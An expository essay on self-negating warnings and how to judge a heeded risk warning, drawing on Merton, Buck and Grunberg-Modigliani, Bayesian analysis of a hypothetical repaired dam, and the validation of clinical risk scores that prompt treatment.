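# Self-negating warnings: how to appraise a risk warning that was heeded

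## What a self-negating warning is

A self-negating warning is a warning that lowers the chance of the harm it predicts, because people who hear it act on it. In the standard example, an agricultural economist publishes a forecast of an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the oversupply never comes, and the price may even rise a bit. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Roger Buck discussed the case in 1963, when it was already a stock example.

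Taken literally, the economist's forecast was false, but the growers had good reason to be glad of it. Someone who looks only at the harvest cannot tell this economist from one who misread the figures and forecast a glut that was never coming. The same difficulty arises with the Y2K bug, the ozone layer and pandemics, where people took costly action and the worst did not happen. Warnings about AI now raise it too.

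### Definitions from Merton to Romanos

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the subject much of its vocabulary. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is mostly about the opposite case, which he illustrated with an invented bank. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. In a footnote, Merton described the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes what people do. He called the type important but did not discuss it further. Sociologists have largely neglected it since. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, remarked that it had attracted little attention, but also left it out for lack of space.

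The footnote contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. On a natural reading, it covers only prophecies that would have come true if people had carried on as before. Merton gave no method for identifying those prophecies. He also held that the phenomenon occurs only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit.

Philosophers of science took an interest soon afterwards. Karl Popper wrote in 1957 of the "Oedipus effect", the influence of a prediction on the event predicted, and Ernest Nagel thought it undeniable in 1961 that suicidal predictions about human affairs are frequent; Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, quotes both. Buck then attempted an exact definition. He used the term "reflexive prediction" for the self-fulfilling and the self-defeating kind together, and set four conditions:

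1. The prediction would have had a different truth-value if its publicity had been different (if the economist had kept it in a drawer, say).
2. That publicity was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that moved them.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the predictor, to whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or to the people whose attention that person draws to it.

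This definition requires that people believe the forecast, so a published forecast that nobody believes does not count. It also requires abnormality, which is odder. A storm warning that residents obey, as everyone expected, seems to fail this requirement even though it clearly prevents harm. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, nevertheless thought the contrast between normal and abnormal conditions was a sound way to distinguish the cases that social scientists encounter.

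Adolf Grünbaum disputed Merton's claim about human affairs. In 1956 he gave the example of a homing missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss on its present course, the prediction reaches the missile as new instructions, and the missile turns and hits its target. Grünbaum asked how this differs in principle from the wheat case. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs. Grünbaum replied that he had been arguing against Merton's account, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they were "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other".

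A warning can negate itself even when the event it predicts is wholly physical, as long as people can interfere with that event. Merton's comet keeps to its orbit because nobody can move it. Harel imagines a physicist who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days, and who judges correctly that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the physicist and invents a technology that does. The prediction turns out false even though the calculation contained no mistake.

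In 1973 Romanos proposed a simpler definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if and only if the way its author formulates and spreads it is "a causal factor relative to the prediction's coming out true or false". This definition no longer requires belief or abnormality, which makes it very broad. Harel's counterexample is a scholar who correctly predicts how many papers will appear in his field's unrefereed journals, and then publishes the prediction in one of them. Publishing it raises the count by one and makes the prediction false, although nobody has reacted to it. Romanos was too strict in another respect, because he required publication to be enough to change whether the prediction came true. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) also counts predictions whose publication only changes the probability of the event.

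A workable definition of a self-negating warning combines Buck's condition, that people believe the warning and act on it, with Kopec's, that their action makes the predicted harm less likely. When engineers strengthen a dyke after a flood warning, the warning is self-negating if their work makes a flood less likely, even though the dyke may still break or might have held anyway. Precautions cannot reduce a risk that was already zero, so calling a warning self-negating assumes that there was some risk, and anyone who defends a warning this way has to show that first.

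### Whether a forecast can allow for its own effect

An economist who knows that growers will react to a forecast could correct the forecast to allow for their reaction. But growers will then react to the corrected forecast, and to each further correction, apparently without end. Some economists therefore concluded that accurate public prediction of social events might be impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that it is possible under stated conditions.

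Suppose, for example, that wheat would sell at $4 a bushel if growers heard no forecast. If the economist announces $4, they plant less and the price comes out at $7. If he announces $7, they plant more and it comes out at $5.50. But if he announces $6, they plant just enough for the price to be $6. If R(p) is the price that results when he announces p, then in this example R(p) = 9 − p/2, and he needs a price for which R(p) = p. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one such price exists if the price must lie between two finite limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with the announced price along the bottom and the resulting price up the side, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the two prices are equal.

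Buck took the proof to describe a forecaster who issues a series of false predictions until one comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this reading a tempting mistake. Suppose that growers react four times as strongly, so that announcing a price of $7 yields $4 and announcing $4 yields $10. Each correction now misses by more than the last. An announcement of $6 would still have come true if the economist had worked it out beforehand and published it first.

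Nobody disputes the logic, but several critics doubt that the conditions are often met. Aubert, in an objection that Harel collects, argues that vote shares aren't continuous, since in a town of ten voters and two candidates, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. This objection is weak for an electorate of millions, where the gaps between possible shares are tiny. Henshel's objection concerns prices. Shops charge $39.99 because buyers balk at $40, and a jump in demand at that point could make the curve jump across the diagonal without touching it. Frey's objection, which Harel develops, is more fundamental. People sometimes invent a reaction that nobody could have listed in advance, as the engineer does in the asteroid story, and then the forecaster has no R to use. Warnings of disaster seem especially likely to prompt such inventions.

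Grunberg and Modigliani conceded one exception, the case where the audience wants the prediction to fail. The forecaster is then like a player in a coin-matching game who must show his coin first. They did not think this case was important in practice.

### Why a warning differs from a forecast

Warnings come close to that exception. People who hear a warning want to avoid the harm and seldom care about embarrassing its author. The falsity of the prediction is a by-product. The author normally wants to avoid the harm too, which is peculiar.

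With the first set of wheat prices, an economist who wants to be right announces $6, while one who wants to spare growers a ruinous price announces $4, the price they would get if they changed nothing. After the $4 warning, the price turns out to be $7. The warning is off by $3, but it raises the price more than the accurate forecast does. The most accurate public forecast and the most effective warning can therefore be different numbers, and a critic who scores the warning by the gap between $4 and $7 penalises its author for the effect he intended.

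In the Book of Jonah, God orders Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh. Jonah runs away because he fears that the city will repent and God will spare it. When he finally delivers the message, the city repents, God spares it, and Jonah is furious that the destruction he announced did not happen.

The same reasoning also seems to justify exaggeration, because announcing $2 might move the growers more than announcing $4. But only the $4 announcement is true once its condition is stated: if planting goes ahead as planned, wheat will sell at $4. Popper distinguished conditional prediction from unconditional prophecy in a 1948 lecture, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*. He argued that the ordinary predictions of science are conditional. If someone heats the kettle enough, for example, the water will boil. A prophecy leaves out the "if" and so assumes that the conditions will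 hold. Popper thought this assumption safe over long periods only for isolated and recurring systems such as the solar system. Human societies are not like that, partly because people learn of the predictions.

A conditional warning has the form "if nothing more is done, this harm will follow, with this probability, by this date". If people respond, the condition is false, so the absence of harm neither refutes the warning, as it would an unconditional prediction, nor confirms it. Forecasters can abuse this by claiming, after a prediction fails, that they had meant an "if" all along. It therefore matters a great deal whether the author stated the condition in advance, and how narrowly. A warning cannot be shown wrong if it has no date and its author will credit any action at all with preventing the harm. If people did next to nothing in response to a warning, the condition held, and the absence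 of harm counts against the warning.

### The preparedness paradox and its mirror image

People who prepare well for a danger see little damage, and many of them conclude that the danger was small and the preparation unnecessary. This effect, called the preparedness paradox, grows stronger as preparation improves.

Biggs found a similar mistake in self-fulfilling prophecies and made it part of their definition. The depositors who ruin the bank do not realize that they caused its failure. They think it was unsound all along and that their fear merely reflected the facts. Merton had noticed that the prophet also cites the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning. In the preparedness paradox, people also overlook their own part in the outcome, but their mistake discredits the prophet, because once the response has prevented the harm, onlookers take the absence of harm as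 proof that there was nothing to prevent.

The opposite mistake is to credit a false alarm with preventing harm. Suppose the economist added up the acreage wrongly and no glut was ever coming. Growers cut their planting anyway, no glut appears, and they thank him for it. They may even overlook the sign of his error, that wheat is now scarcer than in a normal year. This mistake suits those who issued the warning, just as the preparedness paradox suits those who resent having paid for the response. Both mistakes start from the observation that the harm did not come, so examining that observation more closely will not show which one is being made.

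Harel offers the snow leopard as a clear case of a self-defeating prediction, but gives only the sequence of events. Decades ago many scientists expected the animal to die out soon, governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off the list of endangered species. Conservation may well have been the cause, but Harel does not compare places where people protected the leopard with places where they did not. A species can also change category because researchers have counted it better.

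### Four questions that people run together

Arguments over whether a warning was "right" are often unproductive because the word can refer to whether the hazard was real, whether the stated probability was reasonable, whether the response worked, or whether it was worth its cost. These questions require different evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others.

The hazard was real if the harm would have come, or stood a serious chance of coming, had nobody responded. Whether the forecaster's probability was reasonable depends on what the forecaster could have known at the time. If an economist puts the chance of a glut at one in ten, that estimate isn't an error just because later figures show that no glut was coming. But an economist who announces on a hunch that a glut is certain has made an error, even if a glut really was on the way.

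A warning can be right about a hazard even if the response did little to prevent it. For example, wheat growers warned of a coming glut might take a trivial amount of land out of production in the same year that a drought abroad drives up demand for their crop. The drought would then be the main reason the glut never arrived. Crediting the response with preventing a disaster therefore requires more than evidence that the hazard was real.

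The question of cost has a simple first approximation. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody responds, L the loss it would cause, e the share of the risk that the response removes, and C the cost of responding. The response was worth making, on the information available at the time, if

p × e × L > C.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a glut that would cost growers $50 million, and a cut in planting would halve that chance. The cut would save growers an expected $2.5 million. If it costs $1 million, it is worth making, even though nine years out of ten there would have been no glut to prevent. Paying $4 million for it would be a poor decision, even in a year when the cut prevented a glut. This calculation treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small loss, but people who face ruin may reasonably pay more than it allows.

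## What the absence of the disaster shows: a Bayesian calculation

How much the absence of a disaster counts against a warning depends on how likely that absence was if the warning was right and people responded as they did. In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells a dam's owner that the dam may be defective, the owner pays for a repair, and ten years later the dam is still standing. The question is whether the engineer was right.

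### Writing the warning down

The calculation needs a warning with definite contents. For the dam they are:

- Hazard: the dam collapses.
- Mechanism: the builders sealed the foundation badly, and water seeping under the wall carries the soil away.
- Size: a flood that costs the town below $100 million.
- Deadline: ten years.
- Assumed level of action: routine maintenance and nothing more.
- Response: in the first year, a contractor pumps cement into the foundation.

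The engineer should write down everything except the response before the ten years begin. The mechanism determines what can count as a response. New floodgates, however expensive, would do nothing about seepage, so the engineer could not later cite them as the reason the dam held. The mechanism also indicates which other dams should be in the same danger.

The engineer also has to supply probabilities. Suppose he thinks the probability that the dam has the defect is 0.5. With only routine maintenance, a defective dam fails within ten years with probability 0.8, and a sound one with probability 0.02, because an extreme flood can destroy even a sound dam. The overall probability of failure within ten years is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41.

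The deadline matters because the evidence builds up slowly. If a defective dam has the same risk of collapse every year, that risk is about 15%. After two years without a collapse or a repair, the probability of a defect has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.42, which is much too early for a critic to declare the engineer wrong.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation is evidence for the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and no evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on the hypothesis after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

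Without a repair, the dam survives ten years with probability 0.2 if it is defective and 0.98 if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio for survival is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.20. If it survives, the odds of a defect fall from 1:1 to 0.20:1, which is a probability of 0.17. Survival is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against the engineer's warning.

This calculation is correct only if nobody acted on the warning. Kopec argues that when publishing a prediction can affect the outcome, both probabilities in the ratio must take the publication into account. He starts with "strongly reflexive" predictions, where publication alone is enough to make a true prediction false or a false one true. If publishing a warning guarantees that the harm will not occur, the probability of no harm is 1 whether the theory behind the warning is right or wrong. The ratio is therefore 1, and the absence of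 harm is not evidence for or against the theory.

Most published predictions only shift the odds of the outcome they predict. Kopec calls these "weakly reflexive", and they behave less predictably. His example is an election with three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. Suppose she keeps quiet. If A votes for X, then X loses only if B and C both vote for Y, so X wins with probability 3/4. If A votes for Y, X wins with probability 1/4. Kopec then imagines that she announces her prediction over a loudspeaker and that the voters react in one of three ways.

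| What happens | X wins if A votes for X | X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement; all three toss coins | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Announcement; B now votes for X regardless | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Announcement; A votes openly first, and if A chooses Y, B and C both vote for X | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Announcement; A votes openly first, and if A chooses X, B and C both follow | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

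The announcement improves X's chances under all of these reactions. Yet X's victory is weaker evidence for the analyst's hypothesis when B is swayed outright, stronger evidence when B and C follow A to X, and evidence against it when they vote to offset A's choice of Y. To reinterpret the result, one therefore has to know how people would react if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, not just that the prediction helped bring about its own success.

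In *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, Cejka (2022) accepts that publication can change what an observation shows, but he treats this as a statistical bias that standard econometric techniques can in principle remove, not as a deep problem of method. That is plausible for wheat prices, because there is a new harvest every year. A single dam provides no series of outcomes from which to estimate the bias, so the correction has to come from knowledge about repairs.

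### One dam, with and without a repair

Kopec worked through self-fulfilling cases and said that self-frustrating ones are simply flipped. The dam is a self-frustrating case. Let *e* be the remedy efficacy, the share of the risk that the repair removes, and assume for simplicity that this share is the same for a sound dam as for a defective one. A defective dam then survives with probability 1 − 0.8(1 − *e*), and a sound dam with probability 1 − 0.02(1 − *e*).

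| Repair | Survives if defective | Survives if sound | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a defect after survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Removes half the risk | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Removes 95% of the risk | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Someone who falls for the preparedness paradox applies the 0.17 from the top row to a dam that belongs in the bottom row. After a thorough repair, ten years without a collapse should barely change anyone's view of whether the dam was defective, because the repair would almost certainly have kept a defective dam standing too.

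In the table, survival never raises the probability of a defect above the initial 0.5, so the engineer's admirers also have a bad argument, at any efficacy, if they say "the dam held, which proves that the repair was needed". There are unusual exceptions, which correspond to Kopec's reversal. Suppose contractors open up the foundation, leave sound dams alone, and rebuild defective ones so heavily that their risk falls to 0.01. A defective dam is then slightly safer than a sound one, so survival very slightly raises the probability of a defect. A repair that weakened defective dams would have the opposite effect, making survival even stronger evidence that the dam had been sound.

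A collapse after the 95% repair would raise the probability of a defect to 0.98. Without a repair, a collapse is 40 times as likely if the dam is defective as if it is sound (0.8 against 0.02), and the repair leaves that ratio unchanged (0.04 against 0.001). But the repair also cuts the chance of a collapse from 41% to 2%, so this evidence will probably never appear. The ratio stays at 40 only if cement reduces the risk to sound dams in the same proportion. If it does nothing against extreme floods, a sound dam keeps its risk of 0.02 and the ratio drops to 2. The results for survival hardly change.

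### When the remedy is uncertain too

The calculation so far has assumed that the efficacy of the repair is known, but in practice people argue about the remedy as much as about the hazard. Suppose the cement is equally likely to have set properly, removing 95% of the risk, or to have washed out and done nothing. With two possible states of the dam, there are four combinations, each with a prior probability of 0.25. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability of survival, then dividing each product by their total of 0.785, gives the probability of each combination after ten years without a collapse.

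| Dam | Repair | Survives | Probability after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Works | 0.999 | 32% |
| Sound | Useless | 0.98 | 31% |
| Defective | Works | 0.96 | 31% |
| Defective | Useless | 0.20 | 6% |

The probability is 63% that the dam was sound, 31% that it was defective but the repair worked, and 6% that it was defective, the repair was useless and the dam held by luck.

The probability that the repair saved the dam is lower than 31%, because one defective dam in five would have lasted the ten years anyway. If the repair never brings down a dam that would otherwise have stood, the probability that it prevented a collapse is about 25%, including the rare sound dam that it saves. This is lower than the 37% probability that the dam was defective, because preventing a collapse requires a real hazard, a working remedy and a collapse that would otherwise have happened within the ten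 years.

The dam's survival also raises the probability that the repair works from 50% to 62%, even though nobody has examined the cement. Beliefs about the hazard and the remedy, which were independent at the start, now depend on each other. If a later inspection proves that the foundation was defective, the probability that the repair worked rises to 83%, since a defective dam with a useless repair would probably have failed. If tests show that the cement washed out, the probability of a defect falls to 17%. So anyone who argues that the repair was useless is also giving a reason to doubt the warning, often without noticing it.

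### Three dams that nobody repaired

Harel separates a scientific theory, which is a general claim about the world, from the specific predictions that people deduce from it. "All ravens are black" is a theory, and "the next raven John sees will be black" is a prediction. Repairing the dam prevents the engineer's prediction about that dam from coming true, but it doesn't affect his theory about how the builders sealed foundations, which people can still use to make predictions about other dams.

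Suppose the same firm built three more dams to the same design. Either all four have the defect or none has, and the dams otherwise fail independently of each other. Their owners ignored the engineer. Starting from the 37% that remained after the repaired dam survived, the three unprotected comparisons give these results after ten years:

- If none of them fails, the probability of a defect collapses to 0.5%. Three survivals in a row have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if the dams are defective and 0.94 if they are sound.
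- If one fails, the probability is 49%. One collapse is hard to explain if the design is sound, but two survivals are hard to explain if it isn't.
- If two fail, the probability is 99.5%.

After two collapses among the three neglected dams, the defect is practically certain, which the repaired dam alone could hardly have shown. The probability that the cement prevented a third collapse is only about 65%, because the cement might have washed out and the dam might have survived by luck.

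The result depends mostly on two features of the example. First, the dams share one possible defect. If each builder had made his own mistakes, the neighbours' fate would be weak evidence about the repaired dam. Real comparisons are seldom this well matched. Second, the predicted failure rate is very high. If a defect gave a dam only a 10% chance of failing within ten years, three survivals would lower the probability of a defect from 37% to about 31%.

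Doctors meet the same difficulty when a complication has not yet occurred in any of their patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule for more than 30 patients. If none of *n* patients has had the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*. If the risk were higher than that, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5%. After 100 operations without the complication, the risk could still be 3%. Three dams are too few for this rule, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63%. All three would be very unlikely to survive if the failure rate were 80%, but not if it were 40%. Warnings of rare catastrophes usually give a low risk for any one case or year, so a short period without a disaster is weak evidence against them even when nobody responded.

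### What the repair was worth

The owner had to decide before any of this evidence came in, so by the earlier rule, the repair was worth making if p × *e* × L > C. Weather forecasters use a simpler version, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. It assumes that protection works completely, so protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event is greater than C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss.

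For the dam, p is 0.41. With an efficacy of 95%, the repair was worth up to 0.41 × 0.95 = 0.39 of the loss, or $39 million. That figure does not change if divers prove in the eleventh year that the foundation was perfect, because the owner could not have known this when deciding on the repair. Doubt about the remedy at the time of the decision does change it. If the cement had an even chance of washing out, the average efficacy was 47.5% and the repair was worth at most about $19 million. A $30 million bill would then have been wasteful, though it would have been sensible at 95% efficacy.

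The thresholds in real decisions are often far lower. Richardson cites studies that put C/L at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should cover the crop when the chance of rain is 4%. The cover will prove unnecessary on 24 of every 25 such days, even though neither the forecaster nor the grower made a mistake. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show by itself that a forecaster warns too readily.

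There is also a case for accepting more false alarms than average losses justify. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) models a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, with protection that costs a tenth of the loss. In this model, a forecaster should tolerate warnings on 8% of harmless days to minimize the average monthly loss, but on 23% to limit total losses in the worst months. A town with a single dam above it has good reason to consider the worst cases.

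People find it hard to judge decisions in this way. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to volunteers, along with their outcomes. The volunteers understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. One of the original experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692, supports that experiment's finding. People will think well of a dam owner who heeded a warning if they look at the standing dam, but not if they look at the $30 million spent on a foundation that proved sound.

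### Who chooses the numbers

The calculation was easy because the probabilities were invented. Real disputes are largely about what the probabilities should be, and two people can put different numbers into the same formula.

Suppose a believer is 90% sure of the defect and 90% sure that the repair works, while a sceptic gives each a probability of 10%. When the repaired dam survives, the believer's probability of a defect falls from 90% to 89%, and the sceptic's falls from 10% to 3%. Both have applied Bayes's theorem correctly, yet they disagree about as much as before.

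Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, presses this objection against Bayesian reasoning in general. Her target is a proposed solution to Duhem's problem, which is that when a prediction drawn from several hypotheses fails, logic alone does not show which of them to blame. Jon Dorling had applied Bayes's theorem to a historical case in which the moon's observed acceleration disagreed with a calculation from Newton's theory. The calculation also assumed that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6, and he made the observation 50 times as likely if the assumption was false as if only the theory was. The theory's probability barely changes, to 0.897, while the assumption's falls to 0.003. Mayo replies that if the two sets of numbers were swapped, the blame would fall on Newton's theory. The theorem distributes blame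 according to opinions that people already hold, and she asks what justifies those opinions.

She would rather ask whether each hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Under her approach, the dam's survival does not discredit the warning until there is good evidence that the repair was not what prevented a failure, and the repair gets no credit until it has passed a test of its own. Quite often the right verdict will be that nobody knows yet. This approach seems right for a single repaired dam, but the objection is much weaker once there is evidence that does not depend on the repair, because starting opinions then still affect the conclusion but no longer decide it. The believer drops from 89% to 6% if none of the three neglected dams fails, and the sceptic rises from 3% to 91% if two of them fail.

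Using an "uninformative" prior does not settle the estimate. Three intact dams present what statisticians call a zero-numerator problem, where the task is to estimate the probability of something that has not happened yet. One common uninformative prior treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, and after three survivals it gives an expected rate of one in five. Another, Jeffreys's prior, gives one in eight. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such priors can give conflicting advice, and warns that deliberately cautious estimates can backfire when used in later decisions. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative, by putting everything one knows into the prior. For the dam, that would include the builder's record and the age of the cement.

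The efficacy of the response is the easier number to abuse. An advocate who sets it at 100% after the event makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1, and then no amount of survival can count against the warning. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains why this need not involve any dishonesty. He considers a central belief *h* and an auxiliary assumption *a* which together rule out what was later observed, and assumes that the observation does nothing except refute the combination. The probability of *h* afterwards is

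P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*|*h*)) / (1 − P(*a*|*h*) × P(*h*)).

Here *h* can be "without a working repair, the dam would have collapsed" and *a* can be "the repair was useless". If *a* has a probability of 50%, someone who begins with 50% confidence in *h* drops to 33% when the dam survives, but someone who begins with 90% drops only to 82%. The outcome mainly lowers confidence in whichever belief was weaker. Gershman stresses that this is rational inference, not motivated reasoning. A sincere advocate of a false warning may therefore see no reason to doubt it when the disaster doesn't happen.

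An advocate who claims that the repair removed nearly all the risk cannot cite the dam's survival as confirmation, and has made a claim about cement that engineers can check. If the engineer now says that a defective dam had only a 10% chance of failing, the survival of even an unrepaired dam would leave the probability of a defect at 48%. But that estimate also puts the overall risk at 6%, and the most the owner should have paid for the repair falls from $39 million to under $6 million.

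Advocates often have a motive to claim one efficacy for a response beforehand and another afterwards. A campaigner who wants the owner to build a new dam may say that pumping in cement would remove only a tenth of the risk. If the owner pumps in the cement anyway and the dam survives, the probability of a defect is 22% on the campaigner's own figure, and he cannot switch to an efficacy of 95% to keep that probability at 49%. Critics can make the opposite switch. An owner who turned down the new dam because cement would remove 95% of the risk cannot say ten years later that the dam's survival proves the campaigner wrong.

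## Finding evidence that the response did not erase

A response changes outcomes only where people made it, and only after they made it. Evidence about the hazard can therefore survive in places that did not respond, in events that came before the response, and in whatever the people responding found when they looked. The main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, are:

1. Unprotected comparisons, such as Italy, which did comparatively little about the Y2K bug. They show what the hazard does when nobody interferes.
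2. Places that acted to different degrees. If the response mattered, there should be less harm where people did more. But people often do more because they are in greater danger, which can hide the pattern or even reverse it.
3. Intermediate predictions. If the warning named the steps that lead to the harm, observers can check the early steps even though the response prevented the last one.
4. Defects that people found during the repair. These prove that something was wrong, though not that it would have caused a disaster.
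5. Simulations of the world without the response, like those that chemists have run for the ozone layer. A simulation can cover the whole planet, but it often contains the same theory that produced the warning.
6. The theory's record before anyone reacted to it. A good record is a reason to trust the theory, but only indirect evidence that this particular hazard was real.

Each step down the list requires another assumption to connect the evidence to the harm. The order is only a rule of thumb, though. For example, an inspector who finds that a bridge's bolts have rusted through has better evidence than a critic who points to an older bridge still standing in a drier climate.

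### Risk scores that trigger treatment

The most exact methods for this problem come from medicine, where it arises with thousands of patients at a time. A risk score is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of some event, such as a heart attack within ten years, from facts like age and blood pressure. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, the treatment prevents many of the events, and the predicted risks then seem to have been too high.

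Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a score as a "victim of its own success". In their example, a model warns staff when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays out of the dangerous range, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so clinicians may stop using it.

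Suppose a score gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% risk, and that this is correct for patients who get no treatment.

| | Patients | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The score's predictions were exactly right for the untreated patients. It predicted 400 events in total and 130 occurred, so an auditor who compares only the totals will conclude that its predictions were about three times too high.

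The second auditor relies on three conditions: some patients are untreated, they would have had the same risk as the others if nobody had been treated, and treating the others doesn't affect them. The third condition holds for heart disease, because treating one person's heart does nothing for a stranger's, but it can fail for infections. If doctors vaccinate 900 of 1,000 people, the other 100 meet fewer infected people, and their rate might fall to 20% without vaccination. A correct score would then look twice as high as it should be, even to the second auditor.

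Comparability is usually the hardest condition to meet, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe a model intended to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. As in the preparedness paradox, it rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they had done well under the intensive care that hospitals gave them. Sending them home based on that rating would probably have harmed them.

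The same paper describes a model built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For one female smoker, it gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The medication is unlikely to cause the difference, because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself and which the model leaves out. A comparison of countries can mislead in the same way if the countries in most danger prepared the most.

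### When doctors leave the healthiest untreated

Now suppose the score ignores family history. Half of the 1,000 patients have a family history of the disease and a true risk of 60% without treatment, while the other half have a risk of 20%. The score of 40% is still right on average. But the doctors know about family history and treat nearly everyone who has it.

| | Patients | Risk if untreated | Left untreated | Events among the untreated |
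|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | 500 | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| No family history | 500 | 20% | 80 | 16 |

Of the 100 untreated patients, 28 have the event. A score of 40% seems to overstate their risk by almost half, but only because the doctors left mostly healthier people untreated.

If the records include family history, the auditor can correct for this by inverse probability weighting. Each untreated patient with a family history stands in for 25 patients (500/20), and each untreated patient without one stands in for 6.25 (500/80). The weighted number of events is 12 × 25 + 16 × 6.25 = 400 out of 1,000, which is 40% again.

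The correction fails if the doctors treat everyone with a family history. The untreated rate is then 20%, and weighting cannot correct it because no untreated patients have a family history. The correction also fails if the doctors base their decisions on something nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looks.

In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues measured these errors on simulated patients, half of whom received a drug that halved the odds of the event. They divided the number of events observed by the number that a correct score predicted, so an accurate audit should give 1. Ignoring treatment gave 0.76 when high-risk patients were more likely to get the drug. Analysing only the untreated patients gave 1.00 when the drug was assigned at random. But when a strong risk factor that was missing from the data also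 influenced treatment, the untreated patients were badly unrepresentative. Analysing them alone then gave 0.39 and weighting gave 0.38, both less accurate than ignoring treatment, which still gave 0.76.

Treating nearly everyone at high risk makes the weighted ratio less precise. When 95% of patients above a risk threshold got the drug, the ratio averaged close to 1 over 10,000 simulations, but it varied about three times as much as under the looser policy. A single study could easily have been far off, because its result depended on a handful of patients with very large weights.

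Real patients also start treatment at different times. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, deal with this by testing a prediction against a stated plan, such as "no transplant, now or later". When a patient departs from the plan, they stop counting that patient and give more weight to similar patients who kept to it. They applied the method to data on 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for liver transplants. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too sick to stay on the list within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The ratio of observed to predicted risk was 0.98 without a transplant and 1.06 with one, so both predictions were about right on average.

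Their method assumes that patients on the two plans are comparable once their records are taken into account, and that each kind of patient had a real chance of following either plan. In simulations where they deliberately broke one of their assumptions, the method was still less biased in 58 of 64 comparisons than looking only at the patients who happened to follow the plan. But data often don't support the assumptions. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), the researchers could not justify them for their own patients, so their main tests took the estimated treatment effects as correct. They concede that non-circular evaluation "remains challenging". Someone who defends a warning with a simulation is often in the same position, since the simulation has to assume how well the response worked.

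### Scores that stay accurate

A risk score that stays accurate after doctors start acting on it may not be helping patients. A score is well calibrated if, among patients given a 40% risk, about 40% have the event. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple setting that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because if using it had changed anyone's outcome, its calibration would have changed too.

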